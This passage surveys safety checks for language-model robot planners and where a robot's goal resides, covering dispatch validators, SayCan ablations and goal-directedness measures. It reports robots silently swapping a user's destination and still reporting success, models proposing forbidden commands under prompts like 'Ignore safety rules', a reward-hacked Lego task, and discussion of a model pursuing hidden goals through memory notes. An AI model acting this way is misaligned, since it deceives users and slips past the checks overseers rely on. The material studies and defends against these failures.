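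Parada describes a Google DeepMind benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, that measures whether the upper model can predict if a task is possible and call for a person when it isn't sure. The model has to base that prediction on general knowledge of robots and objects unless it also has a record of what this particular controller can do.

Such a record would need frequent updates. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) compares Gemini Robotics 2.5 with an earlier model on the same tasks. Success rose from 0% to 93% at closing a toolbox lid and from 0% to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. An upper model that had correctly learned never to request either task would be wrong to keep avoiding them after the upgrade, even though the phrases and the way of sending them hadn't changed.

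## Checking each step before it reaches the robot

A plan is only text until a program sends its steps to a robot, so software can stop a bad step before then. Several systems from 2026 include a program that checks each step against the robot's abilities, its current state and, in at least one case, the user's request.

### Why classical executives needed fewer tests

Programmers built a classical executive's plans from existing skills, so the executive had to check whether a step suited the situation but not whether the robot had the skill. A language model can write a step that makes sense in English but matches no skill, such as "Carefully organize the workspace", an example from Liu and colleagues. Models also make up properties of objects. In an example from *HEAL* (2025), a model's goal required a chair to be "arranged", although the only available states were clean, free, grabbed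 and occupied. SayCan avoided such errors by scoring a fixed list of skills, but planners that write their own calls need another way to use only the available skills and object states.

### Five checks before dispatch

Liu and colleagues' system, Physical Agentic AI, has two main parts. The Mission Planner is a language model that proposes a list of steps but can't send commands to a robot. The Robot Orchestrator is ordinary code and the only part of the system that can make a robot move. In their main example, a drone searches for an injured person, and a wheeled rover then drives to the position the drone found. The Orchestrator runs five checks before sending a step to a robot.

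| Check | A step that would fail it |
|---|---|
| The chosen robot has the skill | The rover takes off |
| The arguments are valid, and are the ones the user named | The rover drives to a point outside the permitted area |
| The step is next in the workflow | The rover leaves before the drone has searched |
| The current state satisfies the preconditions | The rover drives while it is out of service |
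| Any value produced during the mission is available | The rover drives to the victim, but the drone has reported no position |

The third check relies on a workflow contract, a specification that engineers write in advance. It lists the robots that take part, the skills each may use, the order of the steps and the values that will be known only later. The search mission has four contracts: search and then send the rover, search only, send the rover only, and abort. The planner picks one and fills in the details, so it has much less freedom than a model that writes a program from scratch.

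The fifth check is needed because nobody knows the victim's position when the planner writes the plan. The plan contains only `navigate_to(target="victim")`. When the Orchestrator reaches that step, it looks up the position the drone has published, and rejects the step if there is none or if the coordinates aren't finite numbers.

The system generates the rules for the planner's prompt and the checker from the same specification, so the two sets stay consistent. The Orchestrator checks the whole plan at the start and lets the planner revise it once. It then checks each step again just before dispatch, since a robot may have gone out of service in the meantime. None of the five checks estimates how likely a skill is to succeed, as SayCan's affordance scores did.

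### Giving the planner rules and enforcing them

Engineers often improve a planner's prompt and add a checker at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which change prevented the errors. Liu and colleagues separated the two by running four versions of their system, all with the small model GPT-5.4 mini. In the first, the planner received no list of skills. In the second, it received the list and the limits of the permitted area. In the third, the prompt also included the workflow rules, but no program enforced them. The fourth used the same prompt as the third, with the Orchestrator's checks turned on.

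Each version ran the same 20 missions in a simulator. Twelve were ordinary and eight contained a deliberate fault. In four of the eight, one of the robots was unavailable. In two, the user asked for a destination outside the permitted area. In the last two, the drone either missed the victim or published a corrupted position.

| | No skill list | Skill list | Skill list and rules | Rules enforced |
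|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid skill references | 51% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Plans that could be carried out | 25% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Plans that broke a workflow rule | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Steps wrongly dispatched | 53% | 23% | 23% | 0% |
| Faults stopped | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Average planning time | 1.4 s | 1.2 s | 2.2 s | 3.0 s |

The skill list corrected most of the planner's references to skills, and adding the workflow rules to the prompt brought no further improvement. Neither addition stopped any of the faults. In the third version, all eight faulty steps were sent and six made a robot move. The other two caused no movement only because the navigation software rejected their malformed goals. One rover kept driving towards a forbidden destination until the mission's 300-second limit. When a position was corrupted, a planner without enforcement tried to infer an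 approximate one from the surrounding text and sent the rover anyway.

The checker stopped every fault and blocked no valid step. The 0% was to be expected, because the study counts a dispatch as wrong when the step has an invalid reference or an unsuitable state, and the checker's code refuses exactly those steps. The 23% is more informative, but it isn't an error rate for ordinary use, because the researchers built a fault into eight of the 20 missions.

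The forbidden destinations came from the user, and the planner copied them unchanged, although its prompt gave the limits and it could have flagged the conflict. The drone's errors happened after the planner had finished, so no prompt could have included them. The 23% therefore does not show that the model often disobeyed its instructions. These cases are a good reason to check each step at dispatch, whatever model writes the plan.

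A language model may write a different plan each time, so some of the difference between versions could have been due to chance. Liu and colleagues ruled this out in a second set of 20 scenarios, in which a humanoid loads objects onto a four-legged robot that carries them to another room. They ran the same plan for each scenario with and without the checker, using software stand-ins for the robots. The checker reduced wrong dispatches from 9 of 35 steps (25.7%) to none.

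In a separate comparison on the same scenarios, two of 20 plans broke a workflow rule when the planner had only the skill list, and three did when the prompt also contained the rules. The difference is too small to show that stating the rules made the plans worse, but there is no evidence here that it helped.

Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues (2026) tested more directly in *ROSClaw* whether a model keeps to limits it has been given. They gave a wheeled robot instructions such as "Ignore safety rules" and "Maximum speed, no limits", while a validator enforced a list of permitted commands and a top speed of one metre per second. When the prompt didn't mention the speed limits, GPT-5.2 proposed at least one forbidden command in 12% of trials. Stating the limits reduced this to 9%. In ROSA, a rival framework, stating them reduced the rate from 22% to 14%.

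The validator blocked all of these commands. With the limits stated, the rate was 14% for Claude Opus 4.6, 31% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 43% for Llama 4 Maverick. Newer models may do better, but keeping a limit 91% of the time isn't good enough if breaking it could hurt someone.

The evidence for Physical Agentic AI is still thin. Liu and colleagues tested one small model, and every injected fault was a kind the checker was built to detect. The checker stopped all eight faults, but that result is statistically compatible with a true rate as low as 68%. Engineers wrote all the contracts by hand, and it is unclear how well that would work for a robot with hundreds of skills. Only two trials used real robots, both with the request "bring me the red cube". When the person stood near the table, the humanoid handed over the cube. When the person was farther away, it loaded the cube onto the four-legged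 robot, which carried it across the room.

### A cube for the rooftop helipad

In one scenario from the second set, the user asks the robots to carry the red cube to the rooftop helipad, which isn't on their list of locations. The planner failed in different ways depending on how much information it was given.

Without a skill list, the planner called a skill that didn't exist. With the list, it chose a real skill but kept the impossible destination, writing `place_on_table("rooftop_helipad")`. A simple lookup catches both errors. When its prompt included the skills, locations and workflow rules, the planner wrote `navigate_to_location("dropoff")`. Both the skill and the location are real, so a checker that tests only whether names are valid would let this step through. The robot would take the cube to the drop-off point, and the system would report mission success.

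Liu and colleagues call this "retrieval-induced substitution", because the plausible replacement comes from the information retrieved for the planner. The user wanted the cube on the helipad, but the planner changed the task goal and produced a workable plan for putting it somewhere else. Ordinary validity checks would pass this plan because they compare it only with the robot and its surroundings. The error shows up only when the plan is compared with the request. The Orchestrator's second check therefore includes a condition called request containment, which forbids the planner from replacing an object or destination the user named just to make the plan work. With this condition, the Orchestrator rejected the step.

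This is a single example from one model, but other researchers have seen similar behaviour. Salfity, Anderson and Pryor (2026), in *Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agent*, had coding agents look up a robot's skills and write a behavior tree, which software on the robot checked before running it. Ten of the requests needed abilities the robot didn't have. In simulation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined seven of them and the smaller Gemma 4 31B declined five. On a real robot, each model declined seven. In most of the remaining cases, the agent wrote a valid tree for a similar task that the robot could do.

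One of those requests was to call the elevator, but the resulting tree had the robot navigate and then wait, presumably at the elevator. Request containment, as Liu and colleagues define it, might not catch this, because the plan still involves the elevator the user mentioned and only the action has changed.

The condition also depends on knowing when two names mean the same place. If someone says "put it where the deliveries go", `dropoff` may be right, but a strict comparison of words would reject it. A looser comparison probably needs a language model to judge the meaning, so the check would no longer be fully deterministic.

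Better prompts can make planners more willing to decline. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) paired images with 6,069 instructions that a robot shouldn't carry out as given, such as a request for a rubber duck when the scene contains none. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined 39% of them, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which is designed for robots, declined 16.5%. Prompting raised the Robotics-ER figure to 93.6%. But a model that declined everything would score 100%, so the score doesn't show whether the prompted model would still carry out reasonable requests.

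Sometimes people want a substitution. *Context Matters! Relaxing Goals with LLMs for Feasible 3D Scene Planning* (2025) describes a robot that can't get a clean fork because the drawer is blocked, although it can reach some spoons. A language model proposes nearby goals, and a classical planner tests them until it finds one that the robot can achieve. Changing the goal is a separate step with a written result, so the robot could tell the user about the change and ask for approval. The helipad plan was a problem because it changed the goal silently. A robot that offered to leave the cube at the drop-off point would be more helpful than one that refused.

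### Checks during a skill and before planning

A step that passes every check can become unsafe a second later. *Physical AI* points out that a plan stays valid only as long as the rules, models and information used to check it do. *BT-Agent* (Hübel, Lilja and colleagues, 2026) therefore continues checking after dispatch. Each skill is a behavior tree, and the system tests its preconditions before the skill starts and its guards at every update while the skill runs. If a guard fails, the system sends the controller a stop request without waiting for the language model.

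They measured the difference on a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot that ran a nine-billion-parameter model on its onboard computer. Over nine interruptions, the commanded speed fell to zero in a median of 19 milliseconds. In the trials with operator interruptions and timeouts, the model's next action came after 3.2 to 3.9 seconds. A robot walking at one metre per second would cover more than three metres in that time.

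A refusal is more useful when it includes the reason. In one test, a guard rejected a button press because the robot hadn't looked around first, so the model had the robot look around and try again. When Hübel and colleagues reduced the failure messages in their text-based benchmark to the skill's name and status, success fell by two to six percentage points, depending on the model. Reasons don't always help, though. Cardenas and colleagues' validator gives a reason for each refusal, but in 19% of failures the model kept sending the same blocked command.

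Some validators also check physical details. ADM-Planner's validator checks whether the robot has room to carry another object. *Representation Handoffs for OpenArm-Based Laboratory Mobile Manipulation* (2026) describes a laboratory robot that checks before each skill call whether the required objects are present, whether it has identified them with enough confidence, and whether its gripper is holding what the skill requires. The robot stops if any check fails. When the planner can't produce a valid plan, the system reports a capability gap, which is the right response to the helipad request.

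SafeGate, presented in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026), checks the request before any planning starts, whereas the systems above check steps or plans. A language model lists the possible hazards and any missing information, and fixed rules then determine whether to authorise the request, ask a question or refuse. On a benchmark of 230 tasks, SafeGate authorised 93% of the safe requests and none of the 100 unsafe ones. Of two systems that look for violated constraints, SELP authorised 26 of the unsafe requests and RoboGuard authorised 39.

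When simply prompted to make the same three-way decision, GPT-4o also authorised no unsafe requests, but it authorised only 52% of the safe ones. On this benchmark, SafeGate's structured analysis and fixed rules thus made the robot more useful but no safer than prompting GPT-4o alone. SafeGate also asked questions about only 28% of the ambiguous requests, compared with 91% for GPT-4o. Its rules can act only on hazards that the language model has listed, so if the model misses one, the system may authorise the request by default.

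### Errors that pass every check

Obi and colleagues write that constraint checking catches what an engineer thought to check for and is "structurally blind to everything else". If nobody has written a rule about lids, a robot may carry an open cup of coffee across the room without violating its contract.

Checkers also depend on the data they receive. Liu and colleagues' Orchestrator rejects a position that isn't a number, but if the drone reports a point that is inside the permitted area but ten metres from the victim, the rover will go there. A check before dispatch also can't prevent a grasp from missing. Liu and colleagues leave such failures to the skill itself and to whatever recovery the robot has.

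A valid plan for a misread request is harder to catch. If a person with two red cubes asks for "the red cube" and the planner picks the wrong one, the skill, the object and the order of steps are all still valid. In the study of Physical Agentic AI, the requests were apparently easy to interpret, since the planner chose the right workflow in every scenario, even without a skill list. The study therefore provides little evidence about this problem.

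Salfity and colleagues found that, over 110 simulated tasks, 13 of Gemma's trees passed validation and ran to the end without achieving what the user had asked for. Giving Gemma templates for common patterns, such as searching one place and then another, reduced this to two. With the same templates, Claude Sonnet 4.6's count fell from two to zero. The researchers could detect these errors because they had written a success condition for each task, which people don't do for ordinary requests at home.

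A checker can look for such errors if it has a written goal. The classical plan validator in *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) reports separately whether a plan uses undefined actions, has unmet preconditions, breaks a safety constraint or fails to reach its goal. But a validator can't check whether the goal is what the user meant, so a language model that also writes the goal could make the substitution in the goal itself. The remaining safeguard is for a person to read the goal or the plan before the robot moves, as users of Sangchai and colleagues' robot arm could.

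### What the checker restores

Cardenas and colleagues call their validator an "executive layer" and place it at the same boundary as older executives, which assumed that people had written the control logic beforehand. A checker does much of the same work. It restores the closed vocabulary, tests conditions at execution time as a RAP's context did, and keeps steps in order. It is also fast enough to count as part of a sequencer by Gat's standard, even when the model that proposes the steps is too slow.

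Checking each step restores less of what a classical executive did after a failure. A RAP could try another method, whereas Liu and colleagues' Orchestrator stops the mission and reports the problem. Hübel and colleagues' system comes closer to a RAP because it reports the failure to the model, which can choose a different skill.

The Orchestrator also has no equivalent of a RAP's success clause. It ends a mission when every step is complete. If the cube slid off the tray on the way and no skill reported it, the four-legged robot would arrive with an empty tray and the Orchestrator would still count the mission as finished.

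## Finding where the task goal resides

An engineer can read a docking RAP's success clause to find out what it is meant to achieve. SayCan has no such clause, yet the robot fetches a sponge when someone reports a spill and a soda when someone is thirsty. The obvious candidates for the source of that difference are the instruction, the language model and the affordance scores.

### Changing one component at a time

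One way to choose between them is to change a single component, keep everything else the same, and watch what the robot does. If the robot now reliably brings about a different state, that component helps set the goal. If the robot only fails more often, it may just need that component to reach the goal.

A heating system shows the difference. Turning the dial from 20 degrees to 17 makes the room settle at 17, on mild days and cold ones. Removing the boiler makes the room cold, but it doesn't settle at any particular temperature. Both changes stop the system from keeping the room at 20, so if we recorded only how often the room was at 20 degrees, the dial and the boiler would look equally important.

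Success rates have the same limitation. Unplugging the robot's arm would cut its success rate to zero, even though the power cable doesn't hold the goal. Researchers also need to know what the robot did instead, preferably from several starting positions.

The test can also mislead. If the thermometer reads two degrees low, a room set to 20 settles at 22. The new result is stable, but most people would call it a fault. The error shifts every setting by the same amount, and the user can correct for it with the dial. For a robot, checking for this kind of error means repeating the change with several instructions to see whether the results all shift in the same way.

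### SayCan's ablations

Ahn and colleagues ran several ablations, experiments that remove or replace part of a system, using the same 101 instructions each time. The table gives the share of correct plans in the mock kitchen for three versions of the system. The full version used PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. The second chose skills by the language model's score alone. The third replaced PaLM with FLAN, which has 137 billion parameters and had extra training in following instructions.

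| Kind of instruction | Number | Full system | No affordance scores | FLAN instead of PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One skill | 15 | 100% | 73% | 67% |
| Vague noun | 15 | 67% | 53% | 60% |
| Unusual verb | 15 | 100% | 87% | 80% |
| Steps spelled out | 15 | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Different starting states | 11 | 64% | 18% | 64% |
| Requests from the public and kitchen users | 15 | 87% | 67% | 73% |
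| Long tasks | 15 | 73% | 67% | 47% |
| All | 101 | 84% | 67% | 70% |

Without affordance scores, the system produced 17 fewer correct plans. The largest drop, from seven correct plans out of 11 to two, was on instructions that depended on the present state, such as whether the robot was already holding the sponge. There was no drop on instructions that spelled out the steps. With FLAN as its language model, the system produced 14 fewer correct plans. The drop was mostly on one-skill requests and long tasks, with none on instructions that depended on the present state. The share of instructions it executed successfully fell from 74% to 61%.

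Success fell slightly more when the researchers removed the affordance scores than when they replaced the language model. These results don't fairly compare how much of the goal each component contained, because the model was only replaced, not removed.

The robot was also tested without a language model to plan. When the learned controller received the full instruction directly, it completed none of the 101 tasks. In another version, software replaced the instruction with the known command closest in meaning. This version completed 60% of the one-skill instructions and no others, or 9% of all tasks, compared with 74% for the full system. The controller had learned from short, fixed commands, and when given the full instruction it failed even on one-skill requests that needed no planning. These results show that it couldn't use unfamiliar wording, but they provide little evidence about where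 the goal was.

In another test, the language model wrote its plan freely and software replaced each step with the most similar skill. PaLM planned 74% of the instructions correctly this way, and FLAN 43%. On the instructions with different starting states, FLAN got none right this way but seven right in the full system, the same number as PaLM. The affordance scores seem to have mattered more on those tasks than the choice of model.

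Ahn and colleagues attributed 65% of the full system's planning errors to the language model and 35% to the affordance scores, or roughly ten and six of its about 16 failed plans. Despite those errors, using the affordance scores gave the system 17 more good plans overall.

These figures don't record what the robot did when it failed, so a plan to fetch the wrong fruit counts the same as a plan that makes no sense. The ablations show how much each component helped, but they can't show which one set the goal.

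### One spill, five versions

The spill example can show what the published results leave out. Ahn and colleagues tested the instruction "I spilled my coke, can you bring me a replacement?" and a version asking for something to clean it up. A vaguer request, "I spilled my drink, can you help?", could mean either.

Suppose the robot is at a counter with a sponge and a can of Coke in front of it. Each cell below gives the language-model score, then the affordance score. All the numbers are invented. The table omits "done" because it scores 0.004 every time.

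| What changes | Pick up the sponge | Pick up the coke can | Go to the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: "can you help?" | 0.50 × 0.9 = **0.450** | 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 | 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135 |
| Instruction: "bring me another" | 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.090 | 0.70 × 0.9 = **0.630** | 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.090 |
| Language model | 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 | 0.50 × 0.9 = **0.450** | 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135 |
| Affordance score for the sponge | 0.50 × 0.3 = 0.150 | 0.25 × 0.9 = **0.225** | 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135 |
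| Same low affordance score, and "bring me something to wipe it up" | 0.80 × 0.3 = **0.240** | 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018 | 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.090 |

Changing the instruction, the model or the sponge's affordance score makes the robot pick up the coke. Once "pick up the coke can" is in the list of steps, the model will probably continue with "bring it to you" and "done", so all three changes lead to the same sensible outcome, a new drink for the user. We can't distinguish their effects by testing only this vague instruction.

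The last row separates the affordance score from the other two. When the user clearly asks for something to wipe with, the robot picks up the sponge despite its low affordance score. With the vague request, the robot chose the coke as soon as the sponge's affordance score fell below 0.45. With the clear request, that score would have to fall below about 0.11 before the robot chose something else, and it would then go to the table rather than pick up the coke.

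The affordance score pushes the robot towards skills it can perform easily, and the user can correct for this by giving a more specific instruction. The score depends on the current state and the skill's description but not on the instruction. Picking up the sponge, for example, gets the same score whether the user wants to clean up or have lunch. SayCanPay's payoff score does depend on the task, so this argument doesn't apply to it.

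The bias could still matter to the owner. A robot that is bad at gripping sponges might answer hundreds of vague requests by bringing drinks, and people in the house could reasonably conclude that it was built to serve drinks.

### What the language model adds to the instruction

The instruction is the most likely source of the goal. The model's weights and the affordance functions don't change between tasks, so if the robot fetches a sponge one time and an apple another time in identical situations, the difference must come from the instruction.

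But an instruction usually leaves much of the outcome open. When someone who had just worked out asked SayCan for a drink and a snack to recover, it brought water and an apple. Soda and chips would also have been a drink and a snack. The language model supplied the assumption that people want something healthy after exercise.

Ahn and colleagues also translated three requests into Chinese, French and Spanish. SayCan planned eight of the nine translations correctly, failing only on the French request for help cleaning up spilled coke. Very different text could therefore lead to the same behaviour, which suggests that the goal depends on the model's interpretation and not on particular words. Three requests are too few to measure how reliably this holds.

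Some of the interpretation came from the prompt. In one of its worked examples, the robot responds to a request for "some snacks" by bringing two, a Twix and dried fruit. The designers' choice of two could carry over to later requests for snacks without the users knowing about it.

Replacing PaLM with FLAN was a weak test of how much the model contributes. Both models learned from large amounts of human writing, so they probably interpret most kitchen requests the same way. Swapping them would then not change where the robot ends up, even if the interpretation came entirely from the model. A better test would use a model trained to interpret "help" as a request for a new drink, and check whether the robot fetched drinks from any starting position.

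SayCan originally had trouble with negation, as in a request for a snack that isn't an apple. In an extension, Ahn and colleagues had the model write a short explanation before it scored the skills, which made its interpretation of the request readable. Asked for a fruit-flavoured drink without caffeine, the model wrote that it would bring the lime soda, then chose the steps to do so. The paper reports only a few successful examples and no success rate. If someone edited the explanation to name a different drink, the scores would probably change to match, which would make the explanation one of the places where the goal is set.

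The language model also largely determines when the robot stops. On long tasks, most of SayCan's failures came from the model stopping too early, for example after bringing one object when the user had asked for two. In one nine-step task, SayCan nearly selected "done" at step five.

A robot that brings one soda instead of two could be pursuing the wrong goal, or it could have the right goal and lose track of its progress. We can't tell which from the list of steps. When the robot stops also depends on the affordance score for "done", which is fixed at 0.1 regardless of the request. Suppose that after the first soda the model gives "done" 0.5 and "find a pepsi" 0.2, and "find a pepsi" has an affordance score of 0.9. Multiplying the model's scores by the affordance scores gives 0.05 for "done" and 0.18 for "find a pepsi", so the robot continues. If an engineer had set the affordance score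 for "done" to 0.4, its product would be 0.20 and the robot would stop with one soda.

### Goals built into skills

The skills can also hold part of the goal. Suppose a robot's `throw_away` function carries an object to the kitchen bin, and an engineer changes it to use the recycling crate. The user gives the same instruction and the model makes the same call, but every can now ends up in the crate, wherever it started. The user wanted the can gone, but by the test above, the function sets the part of the goal that specifies where it goes.

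SayCan's learned skills contain less obvious choices of this kind. Reviewers of the training recordings marked attempts in which the robot hit something or disturbed objects unrelated to the skill, and the team left those attempts out. The controller therefore learned to pick up a sponge from examples that didn't involve knocking over the cup beside it. A user would want the cup left alone but wouldn't think to ask for that, and the requirement appears in neither the instruction nor the planner's output.

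Planners can also contain preferences that the user didn't request. In the system built by Liu and colleagues, the planner is supposed to choose, among valid plans, the one with the fewest robots and handovers, which is a sensible default.

Goal content is harder to locate from success rates. Fu and colleagues found that success fell as they removed ready-made functions, which shows that it depended heavily on those functions. A more recent comparison used four different language models in the system built by Ge and colleagues. All four did almost equally well at swapping blocks, where the tools handled much of the sequencing. At folding clothes with the tools, they succeeded zero, zero, one and two times out of five.

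The choice of model may therefore have mattered more for folding, though five attempts are too few to be sure. The block-swapping result suggests that the tools contained many of the steps. Testing whether they also contained part of the goal would require changing what a tool accomplishes, as in the recycling example.

### The people who judged success

SayCan did not define what counted as completing a whole task. Ahn and colleagues left that to human raters, who watched each attempt and judged "whether the robot achieves the task specified by the task string". The raters could accept several different plans for the same request.

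If those raters had insisted on a clean table, they would have failed the plan that brought the user a sponge, but the robot would have behaved the same way. The raters therefore set the standard for the experiment without setting the goal that guided the robot.

During training, raters' judgments determined which attempts earned a reward and which recordings the controller learned to copy, so with stricter raters the robot would have behaved somewhat differently. Their influence was limited to individual skills such as picking up a can, and no rater trained the system on what it means to help with a spill.

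Ge and colleagues' experiments had a similar gap. The model stopped when it judged the task complete or impossible, and the simulator then checked the final state against its own definition of completion. If the check contradicted the model's judgment, the model did not receive that result in time to act on it.

### Goals written as text

Some philosophers think that the goal of a system built on a language model is simply the one written in its stored text. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) argue this about what they call language agents. A language agent consists of a language model and files of ordinary sentences that serve as the agent's beliefs, desires, plans and observations. The surrounding program feeds these sentences to the model, which writes a plan. For example, in a simulated town called Smallville, a character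 named Sam Moore had the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking people for their votes.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents are easier to direct than agents trained by reward. In one experiment, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it according to the height of the red brick's underside. The robot learned to flip the red brick over instead, which also raised its underside. With a language agent, researchers can just write that the red brick should go on top of the blue one.

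In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys in a world with many chests and few keys. In a new world with few chests and many keys, the agent kept collecting keys it didn't need. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect a language agent to collect only as many keys as there are chests to open, because its language model can infer that spare keys are useless.

SayCan fits their description fairly well. Its instruction and its list of steps are both sentences in the prompt, and changing the instruction changes what the robot does. But text has to be interpreted, and in the spill example a different model interpreted the same sentence differently. The planner that replaced a rooftop helipad with a drop-off point still had the user's request in its prompt, so anyone who relied on the request to tell where the robot was going would have been wrong.

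Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would probably answer that people are no different. They separate an agent's readable beliefs and plans from the unreadable processing that produces them, and point out that human plans also depend on neurons nobody can interpret. That is a fair reply to the complaint that neural networks are opaque, but it doesn't deal with vague instructions, where the stored sentence is compatible with several goals and the unreadable processing determines which one the robot pursues. Having the model write out its interpretation would help, as long as the robot then acts on it.

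In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment similar to the one with keys and chests. They told GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model, to reach a goal square on a grid described in text. When it needed a key to unlock a door on the way, it succeeded every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key.

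On another grid, the model could take either of two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it. It collected the key 67.3% of the time, while a model with no preference would do so about half the time. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. The written goal clearly had more influence, but something from training worked against it. A stronger model might ignore the key.

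Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also consider whether the model might have goals of its own and slip them into its plans. They think this is unlikely, partly because the model isn't told that its output controls an agent and has no information about how the agent works. This argument doesn't fit robots well, because SayCan's prompt begins with the robot introducing itself as a robot in an office kitchen, and more recent coding agents can inspect the software that runs the motors. They also argue, more convincingly, that because the model's weights don't change while the robot works, the model could carry out a long-term scheme only by leaving notes in the agent's memory, where people could read them.

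A reader of the forum version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper asked how much of a person's real beliefs and desires text can capture. Text probably captures too little of them for a household robot. People have preferences about noise, breakage and where things belong they would struggle to list, and the robot depends on its model and skills for those.

A different objection, from the philosopher Inchul Yum, is that because language agents are easy to direct, they would also be easier for malicious people to use. In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini agrees that misuse is a serious risk, but replies that Yum should compare the likely harms with and without such agents, including the harm from AI systems that nobody can control. They disagree about the consequences, but both assume that the person who writes the instruction largely sets the goal.

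### Goals as patterns in behaviour

On another view, a goal has no single location. The essay *Decomposing Agency* summarises the philosopher Daniel Dennett's version, in which something counts as an agent if we can predict it more easily by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Cats and countries are both agents by this test. Saying that a robot has the goal of cleaning a spill then means roughly that we can predict what it will do by assuming it wants the spill cleaned, including when someone moves the sponge.

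Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, turn a similar idea into a definition for reinforcement learning. They look at whether an agent's choices are close to optimal for many simple reward functions, each rewarding only a few states. The definition uses only behaviour, so it doesn't depend on which component produced that behaviour.

The pattern view explains why it is awkward to look for the goal in one component, since the goal belongs to the working system. A thermostat dial on a shop shelf has no goal of keeping anything at 20 degrees, and an instruction on a piece of paper doesn't fetch a sponge. But the pattern view doesn't help an engineer work out what to change when a robot keeps bringing the wrong thing. Changing one component at a time does help, even if the goal is a property of the whole system.

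The same behaviour can also fit several goals. A controller trained only on examples of clearing the whole table appears to follow instructions until someone asks it to clear just some of the objects. Arghal and colleagues add that an agent may pursue the right goal but fail because it lacks an ability, and that an agent with the wrong goal may behave well when that is useful to it.

Where the goal resides also depends on what we count as the agent. *Position* (2025), an essay on language-model agents, argues that to govern an agent we must first say what it is and distinguish it from its environment. The choice of bin is the agent's goal if the agent is the whole robot, but not if the agent is just the language model, because the `throw_away` function is then part of its environment. The definition doesn't change where the can ends up, but it may affect who is responsible for putting it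 there.

### Measuring goal-directedness

A robot's success rate mixes up how able it is with how fully it uses its abilities. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two. They define goal-directedness as

$$\text{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{capable}} - R_{\text{random}}},$$

where $R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's average result, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the result of acting at random, and $R_{\text{capable}}$ is the result it would get by making full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means that it used them fully, and 0 means that it did no better than chance.

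In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, and the model could measure it as often as it liked, with some error each time. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. Suppose a model measures well enough to build towers averaging 17.5 centimetres, but its towers average 17. Its score is $(17 - 15)/(17.5 - 15) = 0.8$. To estimate the 17.5-centimetre figure, the researchers tested how accurately the model measured a block when measuring was its only task, then simulated thousands of towers built with measurement errors of that size.

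Every model tested took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but it took no more and built a worse tower than it could have. A robot planner that reports "done" without checking the table again may be making a similar mistake.

The models kept roughly the same ranking across four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is partly a property of the model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash in the system prompt to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it performed well below what its abilities allowed. If the same is true of robots, two planners with the same instruction and skills could aim for the same result but differ in how carefully they check it.

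The models date from early 2025 or before, and the researchers excluded reasoning models because they often made up the environment's replies. The measure also covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that models may have learned in training to keep answers short or finish quickly, which would conflict with careful measuring. A low score could therefore mean that a model is also pursuing another goal.

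To look for the goal inside the model, Arghal and colleagues trained a small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity. The probe identified about 75% of the squares correctly before the model reasoned about its move and about 60% afterwards. Its top prediction for the goal's position was less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids.

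Of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% were right on the reconstructed grid. Many of its errors may therefore have come from an imprecise picture of the grid, with the goal unchanged. Some of that 58% must be due to chance, since there were only four possible moves and often more than one was good.

They then ran a test similar to the one-component test inside the network, replacing parts of the model's activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the agent was in a different place. This changed the model's choice of move only when they replaced all the layers at once, and only at certain positions in the text. A probe could read the goal's location from a single layer, but changing a single layer at the text positions the probe had read from didn't redirect the model.

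The experiments were preliminary and involved no robot, but they suggest that even within the language model, the goal may be spread out, and that being able to read it at one place in the model doesn't mean it can be changed there. The easiest way to redirect the model was still to move the goal square in the prompt.

### Which component fills each role

In a RAP, the same goal specifies the state to bring about, guides the next step, and determines when to stop. Systems built on language models usually separate these three roles.

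| Design | Specifies the end | Chooses the next step | Ends the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking RAP | Success clause | Methods whose context holds | Success clause |
| LLM+P | Goal formula written by the language model | Classical planner | End of the plan |
| SayCan | Instruction, as the language model interprets it | Language-model score times affordance score | "Done" outscoring every skill |
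| Code as Policies | Instruction, with details filled in by the program | Program | Program's conditions or last line |
| URAI | Instruction, with details filled in by the tools | Language model between tool calls, code during them | Language model |
| Physical Agentic AI | Request and workflow contract | Language model proposes, Orchestrator authorises | Completion of the last step |
| ADM-Planner | List of required objects | Language model, with code checking each call | Every object reaching its final status |
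| TypeGo | Instruction and success criteria in words | Language model | Language model's judgment, or a new instruction |
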